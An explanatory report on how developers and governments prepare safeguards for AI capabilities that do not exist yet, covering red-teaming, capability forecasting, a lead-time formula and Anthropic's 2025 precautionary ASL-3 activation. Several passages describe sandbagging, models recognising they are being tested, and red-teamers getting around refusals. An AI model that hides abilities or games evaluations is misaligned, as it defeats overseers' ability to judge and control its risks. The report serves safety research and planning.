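# Planning for AI capabilities that do not exist yet: threshold testing and institutional readiness

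## Why a red team cannot test for an ability that a model does not have

Planning for AI capabilities that do not exist yet means deciding what developers and governments should have ready before a model can do something dangerous. This planning addresses a gap in testing. Companies that build the most capable models test each one for dangerous abilities before release, and the results can be good evidence about that model. But they cannot test its successor, which does not exist yet, and a safeguard against what the successor can do may take longer to build than the successor itself.

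Suppose a developer has finished a new chatbot and worries that it could coach an amateur through growing a dangerous virus. The developer hires biologists to attack it. They disguise their questions, split them into harmless-looking pieces, and pose as vaccine researchers. This is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm or reveal dangerous abilities. The developer may also switch off the chatbot's refusals and set it laboratory problems. This is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, regardless of what its developer permits. The score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out the model's full ability.

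Before the tests, the developer has written down a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. Here the threshold might be "can get an amateur past the hardest laboratory step". A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as a filter on answers, monitoring, restricted access, or protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Each safeguard has a lead time, which runs from the decision to build it until someone has confirmed that it works. If the filter takes nine months and the next chatbot arrives in six, a developer that waits to test that chatbot before starting on the filter will start too late.

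In practice, people blur the line between red-teaming and capability evaluation. The term "red-teaming" originated in military war games, in which a red team played the enemy, and came to AI through cybersecurity, according to an early-2025 account by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. CSET calls a red-team result a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. Testers can prove that a weakness exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there are none.

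### Three ways to find nothing

Suppose the biologists testing a model do not find the ability they are looking for. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to elicit it, or the model may have withheld it by performing below its best, which researchers call sandbagging. Better testing makes the last two less likely, but it cannot find an ability that the model does not have. The next round of training may add that ability.

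Tests miss abilities often enough that there is good data on the problem. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case from hacking. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of memory flaws of a common type. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

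In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, reported in *More compute, more capability* how models perform when testers let them use more tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model succeeded 80% of the time on narrow hacking tasks that take a skilled human about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it did so on tasks that take about four hours. No model finished a simulated network attack, roughly 20 hours' work for an expert, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure and wrongly concluded that the models lacked the ability. On a health benchmark, however, every model's score levelled off within the usual token limit. A score that has stopped rising is better evidence that an ability is missing than a score from a run that the testers cut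 short.

It is harder to deal with a model that withholds an ability it has. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that researchers have produced sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in experiments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a related problem in the testing of Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model's outputs included so many remarks about seeming to be in a test that Apollo Research, the outside evaluator, concluded its results could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment. That case concerned conduct rather than ability, but recognising a test is also one of the things a model would need to do to underperform in it deliberately.

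Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can always answer as though it drew coarser ones, but a model that misses a distinction cannot fake having made it. Behaviour alone cannot reveal an exact imitation of a weaker model, so anyone who argues only from behaviour that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated. The proof does not establish whether any real system could compute such an imitation, so it shows a limit on what testers can certify, but not how often they are fooled.

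### One model, one set of tools, one date

Even if the testers did everything well and the model really does lack the ability, their result depends partly on how they tested. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the harm rate testers observe depends jointly on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat they had in mind and the way they sampled. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even though the model stays the same. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, similarly argues that a claim about a model that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration.

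The date matters because a model and the tools around it keep changing after release. People build better tools for it. Tokens get cheaper, so an amateur can afford a budget that only an institute could afford at the time of the test. Further training changes the weights, which on Mahran's definitions produces a different agent, so the old result no longer applies. A successor model is also a different agent.

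Clean results do provide some evidence, and Kaur shows how to calculate how much. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at some rate p or at half that rate. If n independent prompts all come back clean, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. With 520 prompts, the size of one public test set, and p at 1 in 100, the multiplier is about 0.07, so the odds fall roughly fourteenfold. With p at 1 in 1,000, the multiplier is 0.77, so the odds fall by only about a quarter. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds.

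Skilled attackers do far better than fixed lists of prompts. If a campaign would break a dangerous model nine times in ten and a safe one only one time in ten, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A good red team can therefore learn a lot about the model it tests, at least where the harm is common or the attack separates dangerous models from safe ones well. But every rate in these formulas applies to a particular model under a particular procedure, and running more prompts doesn't make it apply to the next model.

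### Anthropic's biology red-teaming of 2023

Developers have nonetheless tried to reason from one model to the next. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early attempt by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Over six months, leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing a model for harmful biological information, including how to design and acquire weapons. They used a special interface without the monitoring that Anthropic ran on its public product. The experts learned to get around the model's refusals, and Anthropic developed quantitative tests of the model's abilities.

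The experts found that the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed knowledge at expert level. This was rare in most of the areas they studied but more common in some. They also saw signs that larger models did better. Anthropic judged the added danger "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and expected tools to increase it. In July 2023, it said that without mitigation such risks might become real within two to three years, or between mid-2025 and mid-2026. It had already found that a change in training and filters on the model's output helped, and had applied both to its public model.

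The red team tested the models of 2023, but Anthropic's forecast for later models rested on a trend of larger models being more capable and a guess about tools. Because the company kept the sensitive details private, outsiders could not judge how firm the trend was. Anthropic did not treat the matter as settled either, and wanted to measure repeatedly, on future models too, how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine. The forecast also depended on luck, because the experts happened to find a partial ability from which they could extrapolate. If the 2023 model had been hopeless at biology, they would have learned very little about the models of 2025 from 150 hours of work.

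### What has to appear first

That dependence is central to the argument of Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They start from safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Many safety cases rely on two premises, one of which is that a model that shows no dangerous ability in testing cannot do harm with it. Barnett and Thiergart object that tests can miss abilities, since success proves that a model can do at least that much, but failure does not prove that it can do no more. By late 2026, Mahran was calling this point a commonplace.

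The other premise, which concerns models that nobody has trained yet, is that testers will see a milder precursor ability before the dangerous one. For example, a model might be able to diagnose a single failed laboratory step some time before it can guide a whole project. Relying on precursors works only if they exist and testers can measure them and catch them in time. Barnett and Thiergart describe three possible outcomes. In the intended one, the precursor appears early enough for the developer to build safeguards before the dangerous ability arrives. In the second, the dangerous ability follows so quickly that it arrives before the next scheduled test. In the third, both abilities arrive together because of a common cause, perhaps a better elicitation method. Testers also can only look for precursors of dangers that somebody has thought of, and a language model also trained on genomic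 data, for example, might spot biological threats that people miss.

How much this matters depends on the danger. If the worry is that people will misuse the model, a test after training can still come in time, because the developer can decline to release it, provided nobody steals the weights. If the worry is that the model will act against its developer's wishes, training it and using it inside the company may already be dangerous. They conclude that evaluations mark the latest point at which someone must act, and should not be the only trigger for action.

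Barnett and Thiergart argue that an ability could appear without warning, but they don't cite an observed case. In Anthropic's biology work, a partial ability did come first. How often abilities arrive out of order is an empirical question. Even when a precursor does appear first, it may not give enough notice. If it appears six months before the full ability and the safeguard takes a year to prepare, the developer will still be late. Forecasters use other methods to try to estimate how much notice there will be.

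### Rehearsing with stand-ins

Developers can practise for an ability in several ways before any model has it, just as people can hold a fire drill without a fire.

A human expert can play the part of the future model. Holden Karnofsky described the set-up in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. Novices attempt a safe task that resembles part of weapons production, and only some of them can message a specialist. Comparing the two groups shows which steps novices fail and how much a tireless adviser would help. It also tests whether the feared route to a weapon is realistic. Testers can later ask real models the questions that novices asked the specialist.

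Researchers can also train models to stand in for ones that do not exist yet. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built models that hid abilities on purpose. A team of testers could not reliably identify them, although further training recovered the hidden performance. Real sandbagging models may behave differently.

Developers can also test safeguards against stand-ins. Early in 2025 Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that companies had been justifying releases by arguing that their models were too weak to be dangerous, and that researchers expected this argument to fail soon. The tests they were developing instead assume a capable and hostile model. Human red-teamers invent strategies that such a model might use, and the developer checks whether its safeguards would stop them. A tabletop exercise tests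 an organisation in a similar way. Staff and officials talk through an invented emergency, which can reveal that nobody knows who may order a shutdown, or that the only person with the access codes is unavailable.

These rehearsals can all expose faults in plans and safeguards while there is time to fix them. They cannot show which ability will arrive, or when, because the people who design a rehearsal choose the ability it includes. An expert standing in for a model in a chat can only do what experts can do. If the next model is dangerous in a way that no expert is, the rehearsal will have tested the plans and safeguards against a different danger.

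### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes if-then commitments, which several developers have adopted for acting under this uncertainty. A developer promises to have protection Y in place if a model has ability X, and to delay release or even further development if Y is not ready. Karnofsky helped work out the idea in 2023, so he writes as an advocate, though a fairly candid one.

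His worked example is an AI adviser on chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to have a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from extracting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

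People who disagree about when such a model will come can sign the same promise, because those who think it is near expect protections soon, while the rest expect to pay for little more than some tests. The promise also gives a company a reason to schedule its security hiring by working backwards from the date it expects the ability.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) calls the "if" a tripwire capability and sets three conditions for it. It must have a plausible route to harm on a very large scale (a real chance of damage above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of damage above $10 billion), it might emerge fairly soon, and protections against it must be difficult to put in place. His six candidates include the weapons adviser, a dramatic speed-up in finding new software vulnerabilities, and the automation of AI research itself. He pairs them with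 "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could practically run, such as having a model walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes one, no practical test remains that could give reassurance, and he thinks the developer should act as though the ability may well be there.

The "if" still depends on testing, so the promise also has the precursor problem. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, which means acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. That helps if abilities arrive in the expected order but does little otherwise. He has a better answer for dangers that nobody has foreseen. Some protections, above all strong security for weights, are useful against many threats, so they can still help when a developer has planned for the wrong one. Whether companies keep such promises is a separate question, and Anthropic rewrote its own in February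 2026.

An if-then commitment is a form of proactive planning, which means designing safeguards and responses before anyone has observed the capability. Reactive planning means designing them after someone has observed a capability or a harm. Neither is always the responsible choice. Waiting for evidence lets planners learn what they are dealing with, but someone may get hurt in the meantime. Planning earlier risks spending heavily on the wrong threat or holding back a useful product unnecessarily. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this trade-off the "evidence dilemma".

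Karnofsky himself would deal with many harms only after they start to appear. If AI makes fraud easier, the first incidents may lead banks to spend more on detection before the losses grow too large, and he thinks this may be the best way to handle harms that build up through many small events. He also sees no need for a commitment where the protection is quick and cheap, since a developer can apply it as soon as the risk looks plausible. The remaining cases are harms that could be catastrophic the first time and protections that take a long time to prepare. For those, a developer needs to know how much warning it will get.

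## Forecasting abilities before they appear, and how much warning a safeguard needs

Developers get more warning of an ability that grows steadily from one model to the next, because a forecaster can plot the scores and estimate when they will reach a threshold. If the ability appears all at once, there is nothing to plot beforehand. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers argued about which of these happens, mostly using harmless tasks such as arithmetic. They have since tried several ways of forecasting, and enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts.

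### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and listed dozens of cases. Typically, scores stayed near zero or at the level of random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost nothing right until its training used about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much, so GPT-3's results would not have correctly predicted when LaMDA would improve.

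The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much computation, and it beat guessing. The GPT-3 developers' explanation was reasonable, but a planner who relied on it would have expected PaLM to fail too.

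Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mostly from how researchers marked the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and the marker gives credit only if all five digits are right. If the digits are independent, the score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. On a chart of these scores, the ability seems to appear suddenly, even though the model's accuracy on each digit improved steadily.

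They tested this on GPT-3 and its relatives with multiplication and addition problems. When they counted the wrong digits in the same outputs, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. A test with 100 questions will usually miss a success rate of one in a thousand. They also found that over 92% of the sudden abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

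A test that gives partial credit can give planners some warning, because it can show an ability growing while the headline score is still zero. Wei and colleagues had noticed that on six tasks the models' underlying predictions improved at sizes where the scores stayed flat, but they did not think this showed when the scores would rise. Some jumps also remain under a continuous measure. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models on two standard benchmarks by the probability they assigned to the right answer, and still saw a sudden rise.

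Snell and colleagues also point out that what people care about may itself be all-or-nothing. If making a virus takes ten laboratory steps, someone who gets only nine right has not made one. If the steps are independent and the chance of success on each rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing all ten rises from about 0.1% to 35%. To see this coming, a tester would have to measure individual steps rather than only finished projects. The dispute therefore supports the search for precursors that Barnett and Thiergart described, provided that testers know the steps and can test them separately.

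### Predicting a jump from weaker models

Snell and colleagues tried to predict a jump in ability using only models that had not yet made it. They relied on fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, which often lets a weak model do that task. With more examples, even weaker models can succeed. They took copies of openly available models saved at intervals during training, fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples, and recorded how good a model had to be before its score began to rise.

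They measured how good a model was by its pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token and falls as models improve. They found that the loss at which the ability appears, E, was fitted well by E(n) = k(log n)^α + C, where n is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants estimated from the data. They then extended the curve down to the few examples a user might put in a prompt, to predict how good a model must be to do the task without fine-tuning.

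The researchers could check their predictions because larger models had already made the jump on all four benchmarks. The predicted loss was within 0.1 units of the true loss, and in some cases the method worked from models trained with a quarter of the computation that the ability required. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used in large pretraining runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes 18 months, so the method would give 18 months of warning in the best case.

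That would be enough to build many safeguards, but it is optimistic for two reasons. First, the curve describes the effects of pretraining, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied afterwards, including letting a model use more computing power when it answers. An ability could therefore appear without the larger pretraining run that the forecast assumed it would need. Second, the method needs training examples. To use it on weapons work, a developer would have to collect examples of that work and train a model on them, which is itself hazardous.

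*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looks inside the network for earlier signs of new abilities, using simple tasks such as copying a string or completing a pattern. Abilities appeared abruptly, at points that varied with the random numbers used to start training. Each appeared when the model learned a particular attention pattern, meaning that it consistently drew information from certain earlier tokens. When the researchers copied the pattern into an earlier version of the model, that version gained the ability ahead of time. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and more often, but size alone did not determine when an ability appeared.

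If an internal component has to form before an ability can appear, a developer could watch for that component. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this with 30 small language models that differed only in their random start. The ability was induction, which means recognizing a sequence that has occurred before and continuing it the same way. It depends on a component that looks back at the previous token. The models formed this component in almost the same order as they gained induction (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the median gap between the two was about 15% of training.

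Howe also tested his method for false alarms. He trained ten models that could not develop induction, using an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for its own sake. The previous-token component formed in all ten, so the simple warning sign gave a false alarm every time. A stricter rule that combined it with other evidence of the mechanism gave none. Howe recorded each prediction before the data existed, which makes the result more convincing than most claims of this kind. But it is a single-author preprint on small models, and researchers already understood how the ability works. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model would come to plan a cyberattack. Even if someone did, a warning period of 15% of a three-month training run is about two weeks, which is enough time to pause the run but not to build a filter that takes nine months.

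### Rare behaviour in a model that already exists

Other forecasts concern what a finished model will do once many people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from Anthropic, starts from the difference in scale between test sets, which contain hundreds or thousands of questions, and deployed models, which answer billions a day. If each question has one chance in 10,000 of drawing out a dangerous answer, 100 test questions will produce none about 99% of the time, while 10,000 questions from the public will produce at least one about 63% of the time.

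Kaur's calculation, described earlier, used only a pass or fail result for each prompt. Jones and colleagues get more information from the same prompts by estimating each one's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is often above zero even when the model nearly always refuses. The prompts with the highest probabilities account for much of the danger, and a larger group of users will send some with higher probabilities than any in the test.

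To estimate how much worse, they convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores rise almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the number of questions expected in use, and convert the result back into a probability.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written questions for each, so that they could hide most of the questions and check the forecast against them. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. In one broader set of trials, with test sets as small as 100, the share was 72%. Underestimates are the dangerous errors for a developer about to release a model. Their method underestimated the worst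 question's probability about a third of the time, compared with 72% of the time for a simpler statistical method.

A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but the forecast is still far better than treating a clean test as proof of safety. It assumes that the public will ask the same kinds of question as the testers did, which won't be true of attackers who learn from their failures. It also applies only to the model that was tested. A developer can use it to decide whether a filter must be ready before release, but the model is already finished by then, so any filter that takes longer to build than the time left before launch will delay it.

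### Extending the curve of benchmark scores

Most forecasters predict the abilities of untrained models by extending a trend. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to do this on 38 existing models, fitting each method to older models and then predicting newer ones. The simplest method fitted a curve that predicted test scores directly from release dates. Two-step methods first predicted a general measure of quality, then used it to predict the test score. One such measure was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The two-step methods did better when they started from the release date. For the leading models, predicting Elo first cut the typical error from about 12.5 percentage points to 9.5.

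Forecasts made with this method in February 2025 put January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, at 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best available ones. The forecasts for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, were 55% and 66% respectively. The forecast for RE-Bench, which tests AI research work and gives human experts a score of 1, was 0.73.

The dates they attached to particular scores are more useful for planning, and less reassuring. They expected a 90% score on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with the best tools and in January 2028 with simple ones. The 22-month gap comes entirely from elicitation, so a developer that tested its models with poor tools could believe it had almost two more years than it did. For RE-Bench, their central date for matching human experts was December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.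 Anyone scheduling a 12-month project from that interval has to work from its early end.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that they had data on few leading models, that some of their checks covered only two months, and that new techniques for using more computation at answer time might make progress faster than they forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also rated the benchmark itself, SWE-bench Verified, as flawed in September 2026, after an OpenAI audit found that leading models had seen some of its problems during training. A score can reach the forecast level partly because the answers have leaked, and then neither the forecast nor the score is much evidence about the ability.

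### What experts expected, and what happened

Experts can consider things that a trend line leaves out, but in published comparisons they have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Most respondents expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. When researchers ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

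The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory problems. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 virologists helped develop it. According to *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. The o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions from each expert's own field.

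The survey's dates were wrong, but it identified an ability worth testing for. It asked how much each ability would matter, and the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that this increase prompted the researchers to measure human teams on the test and check where the models stood, which showed how far off the experts' timing was.

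The same experts thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. They estimated a yearly risk of 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts synthesise influenza, but only 0.4% if developers also kept model weights private and blocked attempts to get around refusals, and the law made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. On these numbers, the measures would remove nearly nine-tenths of the added risk. These are opinions about a rare event, so nobody can check them the way they could check a test score. But a screening law takes time to pass and enforce, and a legislator who accepted the experts' dates in early 2025 would have thought there were at least five years to do it.

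Later surveys found the same lag in other fields. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel about the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The miss looks smaller in absolute terms because the hard set had 15 problems, according to a comment under the post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the previous four best models had solved three between them.

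In spring 2026 the panel forecast AI models' time horizons, a measure of ability used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The longest for any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from the generalist forecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

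Those forecasts were not low by historical standards, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, models would go from 3.4 to eight hours in less than nine months, yet the median expert gave even odds that they would reach eight hours by 2030. Medians of separate questions need not fit together exactly, but the gap is large, and the experts seem to have expected the trend to slow sharply soon after 2026. A planner who uses their 2030 date is also assuming that slowdown.

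Some forecasts have erred in the other direction. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 forecasters about what share of novices with AI help would complete three laboratory tasks in a 2025 trial. The median forecast was 27%, and the actual figure was 5.2%. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%, and generalists were the closest, with 16%. People who underestimated how well models would do on a written test of laboratory skill also overestimated how much models would help a beginner at the bench. Forecasting a test score is therefore different from forecasting danger, and anyone who sets a threshold has to decide whether it represents a score or a level of danger.

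### The lead-time rule

A time horizon makes the timing problem easy to state because forecasters can describe its growth with a single number, the doubling time. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents could reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks in early 2026, up from tasks of less than ten minutes a year before. That is at least a tripling, which implies a doubling time of roughly seven and a half months or less. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) put the doubling time for its 50% horizon at about seven months from 2019 to 2025, but at only 89 days since 2024. For the 80% horizon, the AI Security Institute (May 2026) estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

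Forecasters build on these measurements. The AI Futures project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the project's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Calculating how much warning a safeguard needs is simpler.

Suppose that ability stands at c hours today and doubles every D months. After t months it is c × 2^(t/D). It reaches the threshold T when these are equal, which gives

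t = D × log₂(T/c).

A developer needs B months to build the safeguard and check that it works, and tests its models every G months. An ability can pass any given mark the day after a test, in which case the developer learns of it only G months later. So preparation must start while the time remaining, D × log₂(T/c), is still greater than B + G. Turning this around gives the early-warning level, the level of ability below the threshold at which preparation must start:

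early-warning level = T ÷ 2^((B + G)/D).

In an invented example, a developer's best model can do tasks that take a person 4 hours, and the threshold is 40 hours, roughly a working week. The safeguard takes 12 months to build and the developer tests every 3 months, so it needs 15 months of warning. Going from 4 hours to 40 takes about 3.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time until the threshold | Time needed | Early-warning level |
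|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 23 months | 15 months | about 9 hours |
| 4 months | about 13 months | 15 months | about 3 hours |
| 3 months | about 10 months | 15 months | about 1¼ hours |

With a doubling time of seven months, the developer can wait eight months, until its models reach 9 hours, before it starts building the safeguard. With a doubling time of four months, it is already late, because its model has passed the 3-hour level. If it began building on the day of the test and had no delays, it would still finish about five weeks before its models reached the threshold. If it waited for the next test before deciding, its models would reach the threshold almost two months before the safeguard was ready. With a doubling time of three months, even starting today is too late, and the developer's remaining choices are to find a safeguard that takes less time to build or to hold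 back the model.

The developer can also change the other numbers. Either testing monthly or taking two months off the build would reduce the time needed from 15 months to 13, which is just enough if the doubling time is four months. The developer can shorten B without committing to the whole cost by doing part of the work in advance, such as hiring the staff or designing the filter.

The doubling time sits in the exponent, so an error in it can throw off the schedule by many months. Suppose the developer plans for a doubling time of seven months and sets its early-warning level at 9 hours, but ability is actually doubling every four months. When its models pass 9 hours, the threshold is only about eight and a half months away, and the safeguard will be between three and a half and six and a half months late. If the developer instead plans for four months and the true figure is seven, it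 starts work at 3 hours, 26 months before the threshold and 11 months earlier than necessary. It has then spent money early and may have built for a threat that looks different by the time it comes. Starting too early is usually the better mistake when the harm could be catastrophic the first time, especially because a developer can finish a safeguard and leave it switched off.

### When the trend is not smooth

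All of this assumes that ability follows a smooth curve, and the rule fails when it does not. Models arrive one at a time, so even a steady long-run trend consists of steps. METR's figure for Mythos was about twice the best result of less than three weeks earlier. If the largest step between one model and the next is a doubling, a cautious developer could halve its early-warning level, from 9 hours to about 4½ in the slower case above. That protects against steps no larger than those already seen, but not against an ability that goes from absent to present in one training run, as happened with the small models in the attention-pattern experiments. In that case, c is effectively zero until the ability appears, so the formula gives no date.

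A model's abilities can also jump because of work done outside the laboratory that built it. For example, better tools made GPT-4 Turbo far more successful at exploiting memory flaws. A developer that tests only before each release would have no test scheduled when such a jump happens.

Many dangers also can't be measured on a scale that keeps doubling. Software tasks can be measured by the hours they take a human, and there are enough of them to fit a trend. The virology test gives a percentage that cannot go above 100, and the laboratory trial showed that a high score on such tests is weak evidence of what amateurs can do. A developer worried about biological weapons therefore has no reliable c or T to put into the formula. It has to use other grounds to decide when to start, such as whether its tests can still rule the danger out.

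## Biological safeguards switched on before proof of danger, 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had put on any earlier model. The safeguards belonged to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard that the company's policy required for models able to give serious help to someone making a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards. Its tests had ruled out this ability in the previous model, but they neither confirmed it nor ruled it out in Opus 4.

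Anthropic's decision was an example of precautionary activation, in which a developer applies a threshold's safeguards because it cannot rule out that its model has the relevant ability. Anthropic published enough for outsiders to follow the decision from start to finish, although it kept some test details and results private.

### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the relevant threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The imagined attacker has funding and up to a year to work, but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic compares what this person could do with the model to what they could have done with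 the online resources of 2023. If the baseline were the current internet, it would rise with every new chatbot, and a series of small improvements might never cross the threshold.

The word "significantly" is imprecise. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and it kept a private list of the abilities that would worry it.

In practice this was a biology test. The Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's report of its results, says the company ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on work by the British and American government institutes. A US nuclear agency tested for nuclear risks and shared only general findings. Anthropic concentrated on biology because a pandemic could do the most damage. The experts it consulted thought the danger lay mostly in help with long projects, in which one or two of the many steps defeat most people. A chatbot that recites a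 single textbook fact is little help with such projects, so Anthropic wanted tests of long, multi-step work.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help an amateur start a pandemic. Anthropic used proxies, safer tasks that require some of the same knowledge and skill, and distinguished two ways of using them. A rule-out test is one that any dangerous model should pass, so a poor score is evidence that the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test is hard enough that a good score is evidence that the model has crossed it. Rule-in tests are expensive and usually need human volunteers. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

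Under the policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed the threshold unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Poor tests would therefore lead to more safeguards than necessary. If the policy had instead required proof that a model had passed the threshold, poor tests would have allowed the release of a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

A low score can rule out a dangerous capability only if the testers tried hard enough to get a high one. Anthropic therefore used versions of Opus 4 without refusal training where it had them, let the model reason at length, gave it search and biology tools, and rewrote prompts after studying failures. On one of the two long virology tasks, the finished models did better than these versions, which is the opposite of what researchers usually expect. A team that had tested only the versions without refusal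 training would have underestimated the finished models on that task.

The main results were as follows. The two virology scores use the model's best results from five attempts.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% |
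| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the bar |
| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | Match or beat experts on 27 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | None |
| LAB-Bench, four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

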